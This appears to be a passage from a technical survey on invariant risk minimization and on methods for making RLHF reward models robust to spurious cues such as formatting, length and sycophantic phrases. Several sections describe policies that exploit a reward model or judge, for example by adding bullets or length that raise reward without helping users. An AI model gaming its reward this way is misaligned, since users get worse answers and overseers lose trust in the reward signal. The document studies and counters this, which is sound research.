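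Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write Rₑ for the average loss in environment e. The objective is to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

If Φ keeps X₂, the best classifier differs between the environments, so no single w meets the condition. If Φ keeps only X₁, w = 1 is best in both.

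This is a bilevel optimization problem. Checking the condition for a single candidate Φ requires solving a separate minimization in each environment, and training a neural network involves a very large number of candidates. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty in three steps.

Invariant Risk Minimization begins by measuring how far w is from the best classifier in each environment. The distance between the two sets of weights is a poor measure because it can jump. Suppose Φ passes on X₁ and c·X₂, where c is small. As c shrinks, the best weight on c·X₂ grows to compensate. For σ² = 10, that weight is 9.1 at c = 0.1 and 91 at c = 0.01, but it drops to zero at c = 0, the correct value of c. An optimizer that moves in small steps would have to pass through ever larger distances to get there. The gradient of the loss with respect to w has no such jump, and for convex losses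 it is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier.

The next difficulty is that multiplying Φ by some number and dividing w by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the penalty as small as one likes. The remedy is to fix w and train only Φ. Finally, for linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single fixed number is enough, and they choose 1. Φ is then the whole predictor. The result is IRMv1:

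minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The penalty is positive whenever scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment. The number λ sets the penalty's weight, and when λ = 0, IRMv1 is ordinary training.

The three-variable example is simple enough to check by hand. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ and squared error, the slope is

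2 · ( σ² · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² )

This is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b is zero and a is 0 or 1. The only linear predictors without a penalty are therefore the constant zero and X₁, and X₁ has half the error. The pooled rule has slopes of +0.59 and −0.59, since its predictions are slightly too large for one environment and slightly too small for the other. Its penalty is small and its error is low, so λ has to exceed about 41 before X₁ beats it.

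### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a dataset built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labeled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random in a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75 percent of the time. They then colored each image red or green so that color agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test environment.

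| Training | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training learns the color because color is the better predictor in both training environments. IRMv1 is almost 17 points less accurate than ordinary training in those environments, but about 50 points more accurate in the test environment. These figures somewhat overstate IRMv1's performance. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer would not have in advance.

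### Too few environments

Two environments were enough to expose one varying feature, but text and images have many. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how the number of environments has to grow with the number of varying features. In the paper's model, the label has a fixed relationship with some features, while its relationship with others depends on the environment.

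Take two varying cues, such as bullets and bold type, each measured on a scale with the same amount of random noise. The table gives their average values in approved answers, and rejected answers have the opposite values:

| Environment | Bullets | Bold type | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second training environment | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| New environment | −2 | 1 | −1 |

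Each cue varies between the training environments, but their sum does not. A representation that contains the sum has the same best classifier in both environments, so it meets IRM's condition. It also has more information than the invariant features alone, so it predicts better and minimizing the loss favors it. In the new environment, however, the sum's correlation with the label reverses.

The weights of such a combination must satisfy one equation for each training environment. With d varying features there are d weights, so a solution generally exists when there are d or fewer environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more than d environments and generally fails otherwise. A hundred varying features would require at least 101 environments. With too few environments, some predictors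 that use only varying features meet the condition and have a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

For nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features in regions where the varying features look like those of a training environment. Elsewhere it uses all the features, as ordinary training would. Hardly any training inputs fall outside these regions, so the penalty is tiny. With 100 varying features and one choice of region size, the predictor differs from the ideal one on at most about 4 training examples in a million. In a test environment far enough from the training environments, almost every input falls outside the regions. If the correlations are reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97 percent of the time.

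The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and would score well, but it does not show that training a real network would find it. Kamath and colleagues object that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. They cite later work that finds an advantage for IRM only when environments overlap substantially. Logs from different groups of users may well overlap that much, but a policy that moves away from the logged answers takes the reward model into the region where this predictor fails.

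### Rules that pass without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure, which neither unlimited data nor additional environments would cure. Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two cues and a label, all with values −1 or 1. Shape agrees with the label 90 percent of the time everywhere. Color agrees 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 75 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test environment. The output is a number whose sign is the guess and whose size is the confidence. All three methods guess the label from the shape, but they differ in how much their confidence depends on color:

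| Training | Confidence if color matches shape | Confidence if it does not | Loss in training | Loss in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM correctly ignores color. IRMv1 relies on color more than ordinary training does and has the highest loss of the three in the test environment.

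This happens because IRMv1's penalty measures only whether scaling all predictions up or down together would help. When color matches shape, the correct confidence is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so the rule's prediction of 0.956 is too high in both. When they conflict, the correct values are 0.385 and 0.5, so its prediction of 0.294 is too low in both. Scaling down would improve the matching cases and worsen the conflicting ones. These effects cancel exactly, so the slope is zero even though the rule is not invariant. Exact IRM would reveal the problem because it allows classifiers that adjust the two cases separately.

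More environments of the same kind do not help. The slope changes linearly with the reliability of color, so a rule with zero slope in two environments has zero slope in all of them. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the failure with neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, although IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training there, rather than worse as in theory.

They also found that the strict version of the condition is fragile. They took three environments where it recovers the invariant rule and changed each frequency by at most half a percentage point, as happens with a finite sample. After that, only the constant zero rule met the condition exactly. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but there is no known principle for choosing λ.

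Even exact IRM can select a poor rule when more than one rule is invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant rules, one with a loss of 0.47 in every environment and one whose loss varies by environment. IRM selects the second rule if its loss is slightly lower than the first rule's in the training environments, even though it reaches almost 0.50 in others.

### Finding the environments

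All of this assumes that somebody has labeled the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) propose a method that doesn't need the labels in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL). EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then looks for the division of the data into two groups that gives this model the highest IRM penalty. An invariant method then trains a new model with these groups as its environments. If the ordinary model relies on color, this division puts images whose color agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. Color then predicts opposite labels in the two groups, so they differ more than environments where color agrees with the label 80 and 90 percent of the time.

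On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4 percent accuracy in the test environment without environment labels, while IRM reached 65.5 percent with them. On a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, EIIL raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 60.3 to 78.7 percent, and a method given the combinations reached 84.6 percent. In detecting toxic comments, EIIL raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 61.6 to 67.0 percent, but Creager and colleagues used labeled groups to choose the settings for that task.

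EIIL works only if the ordinary model has learned the wrong feature. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10 percent of the labels in Colored MNIST, shape became a better predictor than color, and the ordinary model learned shape. EIIL then built environments in which shape was unreliable, and the final model did poorly.

No method could avoid this problem in general. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove it with two processes that have different invariant features but produce the same pooled data:

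| Process | Environment | Shape agrees with label | Color agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| | Pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Color is invariant | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| | Pooled | 75% | 85% |

Given the label, shape and color are independent in every environment, so the pooled datasets match in every respect. An algorithm that sees only the pooled data must treat both processes alike, and it will be wrong about one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar rival process exists for essentially any such dataset. They also built image versions of both processes and measured accuracy in new environments:

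| Training | Has environment labels | Shape is invariant | Color is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL therefore succeeded on the original dataset because it assumed that the easier feature is the wrong one, which happened to be true there. In a reward model, the easier feature may be a cue such as bullet points, but it may also be a clear sign of quality, such as whether a program runs.

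Lin and colleagues' own method needs an additional variable recorded with each example, such as a time or place, and learns how to divide the data by it. They derive conditions under which this recovers the invariant features, and in their experiments it performs about as well as IRM with the true environment labels. Rating logs usually include such variables, among them the date and the model that wrote the answer. Researchers still use methods that infer environments from the inputs alone. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) warns that groups found by clustering may not match the real environments and looks for an alternative that does not use IRM.

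### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the IRM paper, ran the largest early comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They released a set of benchmarks called DomainBed and trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They chose each method's settings in three ways. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

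| Settings chosen by accuracy on | All datasets: ordinary | All datasets: IRM | Colored MNIST: ordinary | Colored MNIST: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM clearly outperforms other methods only when its hyperparameters are chosen using data from the test environment. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out training data favors a model that relies on color, because color predicts the label about 85 percent of the time in that data and shape only 75 percent. To benefit from IRM, a developer needs at least a small sample from conditions in which the misleading cue fails.

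Most of these datasets, however, do not pose the problem IRM addresses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environments change what the images look like but probably not which label an image should have. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ordinary training should do well when people label images consistently, because the image then causes the label and the relationship is stable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also do not claim that improvement is impossible.

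Later comparisons have mostly reached the same result. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training was also hard to beat on WILDS, a collection of more realistic shifts, and when the data stay spread over many devices. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative objective significantly better than ordinary training, and several were significantly worse in one of its two settings. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports an average accuracy of 61.6 percent for IRM and 63.3 percent for ordinary training on five of the DomainBed datasets, though it warns that averages can mislead.

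Some newer methods do better. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies of 81.1 percent for IRM, 83.8 for ordinary training and 85.5 for Fishr. Fishr makes the variance of the training gradients similar across environments, so some form of invariance can evidently help even where IRM's version does not.

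IRM may also do badly because modern networks are large. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss left to reduce in any environment, so the IRM penalty is close to zero whatever features the network uses. Lin and colleagues cite work that attributes IRM's weakness in large networks mainly to this overfitting. They also cite methods meant to reduce the overfitting by making the network sparse or reweighting the examples.

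*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) writes many of the variants in a common form, as the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty. V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments. This can be more stable than IRMv1, but it would fail on the three-variable example, where the causal rule has losses of 10 and 20 and the pooled rule has nearly equal ones. CLOvE penalizes gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy in each environment. In principle, this would catch the rule that IRMv1 missed in the two-cue example, since that rule's confidence was wrong in every case. Both variants still need enough environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to several alternatives, including V-REx's penalty.

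By 2026 researchers were applying these ideas to language models. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) builds on IRM to correct individual facts in models that handle both text and images. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) use a related approach to train models to reason. They observe that earlier invariance methods were designed mainly to classify images or table rows, so the benchmark results are only weak evidence about how such methods would work on a model that scores or writes long answers.

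## Invariance applied to learned rewards

In Colored MNIST, the experimenters chose each image's color based on its label, so the color was an effect of the label. The features of a chatbot's answer cannot be effects of its rating, because the answer comes first. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) treats these as different prediction problems. Predicting a film review's star rating from its text is *anti-causal*, because the reviewer's opinion produced the words. Predicting how many shoppers will mark a product review as helpful is *causal*, because shoppers vote on existing text, as raters of AI answers do.

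A feature that does not affect approval must therefore become correlated with it in some other way. The two may share a common cause, such as the source model in the running example. Selection can also correlate them, when an answer's chance of entering the log depends on both the feature and whether the user approves. Suppose users dislike half of all answers, with or without bullets, and are equally likely to rate any answer, except that dissatisfied users rate bulleted answers half as often. Recorded approval is then 67 percent for bulleted answers and 50 percent for the others. Finally, a cue can still predict approval after controlling for a poor measure of quality, even if it would not after controlling for an exact one.

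### A cue whose weight changes

Let quality Q and formatting F now be continuous grades, each with variance 1, and let r be their correlation. Approval equals Q, so raters ignore formatting. The reward model cannot observe Q and reads X from the text, where X is Q plus independent noise of variance 1. Regressing approval on X and F gives

weight on X = (1 − r²) / (2 − r²)
weight on F = r / (2 − r²)

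Suppose the log has two environments, one with r = 0.8 and one with r = 0.2:

| Regression | Weight | r = 0.8 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On X and F | X | 0.265 | 0.490 |
| | F | 0.588 | 0.102 |
| On X alone | X | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training uses F because it cuts the mean squared error in the first environment from 0.5 to 0.265. With equal amounts of data from both environments, the pooled weights are 0.429 on X and 0.286 on F, so each unit of formatting a policy adds raises its reward by 0.286 points without changing approval.

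Comparing the two environments exposes the cue because only the regression on X alone gives the same weight in both. The rule 0.5X is the only nonzero linear predictor that IRMv1 does not penalize here, but it beats the pooled rule only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 119.

### A bias whose weight stays the same

Now let approval be Q + 0.5L, where length L has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. Regressing approval on X, F and L gives length a weight of 0.5 in both environments and leaves the other weights unchanged. An invariant method removes F and keeps L, so the reward becomes 0.5X + 0.5L. If the intended outcome V depends only on Q, a policy that lengthens its answers by one unit raises both reward and approval by 0.5 without benefiting users.

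The method's result is correct, because length does cause approval. Comparing environments with the same raters helps explain why approval is high, but it can't show whether high approval produces V, even with a hundred more such environments. With a record of outcomes, we could regress V instead of approval on the same features, and length would get a weight of zero.

The result can change if raters differ in their biases. If one group's approval is Q + 0.8L and another's is Q + 0.2L, the weight on length varies, so an invariant method drops length, including the 0.2 that both groups share. But it would also drop length if long answers really helped users and one group was better at noticing this. It could even drop quality. Suppose experts approve according to Q and novices, who miss many errors, according to 0.5Q. The weight on X is then 0.5 for experts and 0.25 for novices, so neither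 rule is invariant. Using varied raters therefore removes a bias safely only if the raters respond to quality in the same way but differ in the bias.

### Choosing environments

Splitting a log by source model or prompt source does not change how raters judge responses, but it can change how strongly a cue correlates with quality. Such splits are therefore useful for finding correlated cues, as long as the reward model measures quality equally well in every group. If the noise in X has variance 1 for coding questions and 3 for medical ones, the weight on X, when it is the only predictor, is 0.5 for coding and 0.25 for medical, so even quality fails the invariance test.

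Splitting by rater group changes the process that produces approval, which violates the basic assumption of invariant causal prediction. But this split is the only one of these that can reveal a rater bias.

Policy checkpoints, the versions of a policy saved during training, are a third option. Once a policy has learned to put bullets in every answer, bullets no longer indicate quality, so its answers provide a contrast that an old log may lack. They may also contain features that never occurred before. People have to rate these new answers. Scoring them with the reward model would be circular, because it applies the same rule to every answer and would look invariant whatever features it relied on.

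The wording of a prompt can also define an environment. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the same underlying request to a model in different forms. Some forms, such as multiple choice, allow the answer to be checked automatically. Others, including common jailbreak templates, are open-ended and usually need a language model as judge, which is less reliable. The researchers first consider V-REx's penalty on differences in average reward between environments. If the average reward is 0.9 on the checkable form and 0.6 on the open-ended one, training can remove the difference by lowering the reward on the checkable form to 0.6.

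Their remedy holds the checkable form's reward fixed, so the penalty changes only the open form's reward. If the open form earns less than the checkable form, the penalty raises its reward. If it earns more, the penalty lowers its reward, on the assumption that the policy is exploiting the judge. They trained policies this way on safety, moral reasoning and math, and report gains of 12.71 percent in accuracy across forms of the same request and 33.49 percent in consistency on unfamiliar data. The developer has to specify in advance which form is trustworthy, but the comparison then provides evidence about whether the answer is right, which cannot be obtained by comparing two sets of biased ratings.

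### Demonstrators as environments

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of from ratings. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) added the IRM penalty to this method and treated each demonstrator or group of demonstrators as an environment. They assumed that all demonstrators perform the task nearly optimally but differ in how they prefer to do it. Pooling their demonstrations can make one group's habits look like part of the goal. Researchers don't have to name these habits in advance, but they do need a record of who gave each demonstration.

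In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behavior, and the penalty for demonstrator e is

‖ average features in e's demonstrations − average features of the behavior the reward predicts ‖²

The first test used a small grid, where three groups of demonstrators take different paths from the bottom left corner to the top right and one group supplies most of the data. The learned reward overfitted the demonstrated paths without the penalty, but reflected all the paths when the penalty was added. On another grid, where five sets of demonstrations all move to the right, only the reward learned with the penalty rose steadily in that direction.

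They then learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten demonstrations each, changed the physics of the simulation, and trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. The table shows the true reward these policies earned on four of the tasks after the robots' body mass was changed. The smoothness penalty, included for comparison, limits how sharply the reward can change between similar inputs and does not involve the demonstrators.

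| Task | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Rewards learned with the invariance penalty transferred far better than unpenalized ones on the first three tasks. The smoothness penalty achieved most of the same gain there, so much of the benefit may come from restraining the reward by any means. With two other learning algorithms, the invariance penalty had a clearer lead on most tasks. The researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to an expert policy's actions, which is a weak imitation of people with different preferences. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty's weight separately for each task, and they name the lack of an automatic way to do so as the method's main limitation. The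 penalty would not remove a habit that every demonstrator shared, just as collecting ratings does not remove a liking for long answers that every rater shares.

### Penalizing dependence on a named attribute

A developer who already suspects an attribute can penalize the reward for depending on it, without any environments. Veitch and colleagues define a predictor f as *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute Z if

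f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z. A log never contains both versions of the same text, so they derive independences that such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. If the text causes the label and a common cause links Z with the label, the prediction must be independent of Z. If the label causes the text, the prediction must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. The second rule also applies to some cases of selection. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and satisfying the right one does not guarantee invariance.

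The first rule assumes that Z and the rest of the text have no common cause. Bullets in the running example violate this, because they share a cause with quality. The continuous example shows how much the choice matters. These are the weights that give the lowest error when a penalty is strong enough to enforce independence completely:

| Penalty | Weight on bullets (r = 0.8, approval = Q) | Weight on length (approval = Q + 0.5L) |
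|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.5 |
| Reward independent of the attribute | −0.212 | 0 |
| Reward independent of it at equal approval | 0 | 0.278 |

Complete independence works for length but not for bullets. Bulleted answers are better on average, so the reward can be independent of bullets only if it subtracts points for them, and a policy would then gain by removing them. The error rises to 0.905, compared with 0.5 for the rule that uses X alone. Independence at equal approval works for bullets but leaves length with more than half its weight. Among equally approved answers, the long ones are worse, so the reward has to credit length to offset this. A developer therefore needs to know whether an attribute is a correlated cue or a rater bias before choosing the penalty.

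Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied both penalties to reward models. They sort answers into bins by the unwanted attribute, such as length, and add this term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′), summed over pairs of bins

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by searching a large set of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between them. The unconditional version compares all answers, and the conditional version compares chosen and rejected answers separately. In every experiment, the researchers named the attribute in advance and trained a policy on the resulting reward, starting from Llama-3 8B.

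For sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer in 80 percent of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20 percent. They drew 50 answers to each test question from the trained policies. All 50 showed the behavior on 92.67 percent of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.64 percent with the unconditional penalty and 19.78 percent with the conditional one. This test favors the conditional penalty because the researchers added the phrase according to the label, whereas in real ratings an answer's wording influences its label. The user also suggests the correct answer in the prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but provides little evidence about agreement with users who are wrong.

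A second experiment used reviews from which the researchers had removed some examples so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The policies had to classify reviews as positive or negative. Averaged over three concepts per dataset, the results for reviews that mention the concept were:

| Reviews | Accuracy: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional | Size of bias: ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
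|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced the bias most on all three datasets, but it lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, with 60 demographic bins, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one. However, one component, implicit gender bias, rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty. For length, they report better win rates than an ordinary reward with a length penalty, and stronger settings ranked shorter answers higher. They did not test whether those shorter answers deserved to rank higher.

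Another approach suppresses named attributes after training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) apply it to length, the number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. For each attribute, they find the neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls most consistently with it, and fix those neurons at their median values. This changes fewer than 2 percent of the neurons. They then use the edited reward models to label pairs of answers and train policies on those labels.

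With a small reward model called GRM, the edit raised a Llama policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5 to 50.1 percent, and its length-corrected win rate from 37.5 to 41.9 percent. Subtracting points for length instead gave a lower uncorrected win rate (40.2 percent) but a higher corrected one (44.5 percent). Which method did better depends on whether some of the longer answers' wins reflected better quality, which can't be determined from either measure. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) addresses several shortcuts at once during training by comparing answers with a similarity measure that stays the same when the shortcut attributes change.

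### Separating factors without naming them

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, a method that doesn't need a list of attributes to penalize. Few developers would have put goblins on such a list. CausalRM divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first alone. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation so that this predictor fails. Two further training terms limit how much information the first part carries and ensure that the two parts together still describe the answer.

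This objective moves whatever predicts preferences into the first part. In the running example, bullets and length both predict approval, so the objective alone gives no reason to expect either to end up in the discarded part. The limit on information may remove weak cues, but it does not distinguish them from weak causes. CausalRM also has no environments to compare.

CausalRM did well in experiments nonetheless. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of chosen and 20 percent of rejected answers in the training data, then added it at random to test answers. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM, compared with training on clean data. On math, CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with solution length.

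The researchers also trained policies on the rewards. For math problems, the share of correct final answers is close to the intended outcome:

| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons, new benchmarks | Correct answers by trained policy, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM produced the best policy, but the policy from GoalRM, which learns representations of the goal without separating causal from non-causal factors, scored within about a point of it. InfoRM, which limits information in the same way as CausalRM but does not split the representation, was almost as accurate on comparisons as the ordinary model but led to a far worse policy. The dialogue experiments had no such check on the outcome. A language model judge rated CausalRM's policy better than the ordinary one in 51.3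 percent of comparisons on new benchmarks and worse in 16.1 percent, with ties in the rest.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* uses the prompt to determine which features of an answer matter. It trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The content those answers share should reflect the intention behind the prompt, while their differences in style should average out. The method then uses the reconstruction error to adjust the reward model's training.

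The decoder does not require a list of artifacts, but it relies on the assumption that artifacts are independent of the prompt. This assumption fails if, for example, requests for instructions draw longer answers than factual questions do. In 87.7 percent of test cases, the decoder rated the original answer as closer to the prompt than a version rewritten to be longer or more flattering. It did no better than chance at distinguishing answers that people had chosen from those they had rejected. The adjusted reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.22 to 86.83 percent. Accuracy on safety questions fell slightly, because a refusal can look like an off-topic answer. The researchers used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers, not to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and this raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.3 to 49.9 percent.

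### Training on rewritten answers

The remaining approach changes the training data. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits answers without changing their meaning and tracks how much the edits change the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs whose gap changes a lot get less weight in training.

CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds new pairs instead. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine quality. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model is trained to score the better version higher. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so training on these pairs alone could lead the reward model to score longer answers higher.

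CROME counters this with pairs that should tie. It takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them as equally good. Two answers about a broken printer are equally useless to someone who asked about bread, however long or well formatted they are. The loss for such a pair is

−½ [ln σ(gap) + ln σ(−gap)]

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2. Nobody has to name the unwanted attributes, but the tie pairs only show that these attributes are worth nothing when the content is irrelevant. They do not show what length is worth in an answer to the right question.

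With the base model Gemma-2-9B and a Bradley–Terry reward, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1 percent with ordinary training to 85.5 percent. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 83.5 percent but did better than CROME on the hardest chat questions. CROME did worse without tie pairs than with any kind of tie pair tested. Paraphrasing was a less reliable way to create ties because it can accidentally change the content.

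The researchers tested CROME by using it to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, not by training a policy on its reward. When each reward model chose from 32 answers, a language model judge preferred CROME's choice in 44.8 percent of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9 percent. This method finds only answers that the original policy already produces fairly often, so it tests a reward model less severely than reinforcement learning does. Better benchmark scores also cannot show that a shortcut is gone.

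CROME's causal model assumes that the attributes determining quality would have the same effect if someone else labeled the answers. A preference for length meets that condition whenever all labelers share it. CROME removes such a preference only if the language model leaves length off its list of what makes an answer good. CROME can therefore correct a bias that comparing environments would keep, but it relies on that list instead of evidence about the outcome. For a user who needs ten steps to repair a computer, the correction helps only if the list includes completeness.

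## Testing a reward model with edited responses

Developers can test which features a reward model depends on by editing an answer and scoring it again, as often as they like, rather than inferring those features from a log. An edit can change only the bullets, whereas logged answers may differ in other ways too.

The quantity to estimate is the average effect of an attribute on the reward:

effect = average of [ r(x, y with the attribute) − r(x, y without it) ]

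where the two versions of each answer y differ in nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, also average separately over answers that originally had the attribute and answers that did not. These averages can differ considerably. Removing the bullets from ten repair steps may cost more reward than adding bullets to a single sentence gains.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

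Editing thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so researchers ask a language model to change one attribute and nothing else, but language models tend to change other things too. In one test, Reber and colleagues used an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review started with a vowel, was full of typos, and got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

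*RATE* addresses this by rewriting the review a second time. GPT-4o changed the second version to start with a vowel again. This third version had correct spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the second version with the third gives an effect of zero, because GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both.

The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for a good answer and 0.3 for bullets, and subtracts 1 for typos. The older source model makes typos in half of its answers and the newer one makes none. The rewriter always corrects typos.

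| Comparison | Answers that had bullets | Answers that had none | Estimated effect of bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged answers with and without bullets | | | 1.32 |
| Original and rewrite | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Rewrite and second rewrite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first estimate is more than four times the true effect because bulleted answers are better on average, which adds 0.72 points, and have fewer typos, which adds 0.30 points. A single rewrite holds quality fixed but also corrects typos, which lowers the estimate for answers that had bullets and raises it for the others. These errors do not cancel because typos are more common in answers without bullets.

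Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting correctly estimates an attribute's average effect on the reward under two assumptions. The rewriter's unrequested changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without changing it. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter adds a heading whenever it adds bullets and deletes it whenever it removes them. The estimate then includes the effect of the heading. The second assumption fails if bullets raise the reward more in tidy answers than in messy ones. The method then measures the effect of bullets in answers that the rewriter has already tidied.

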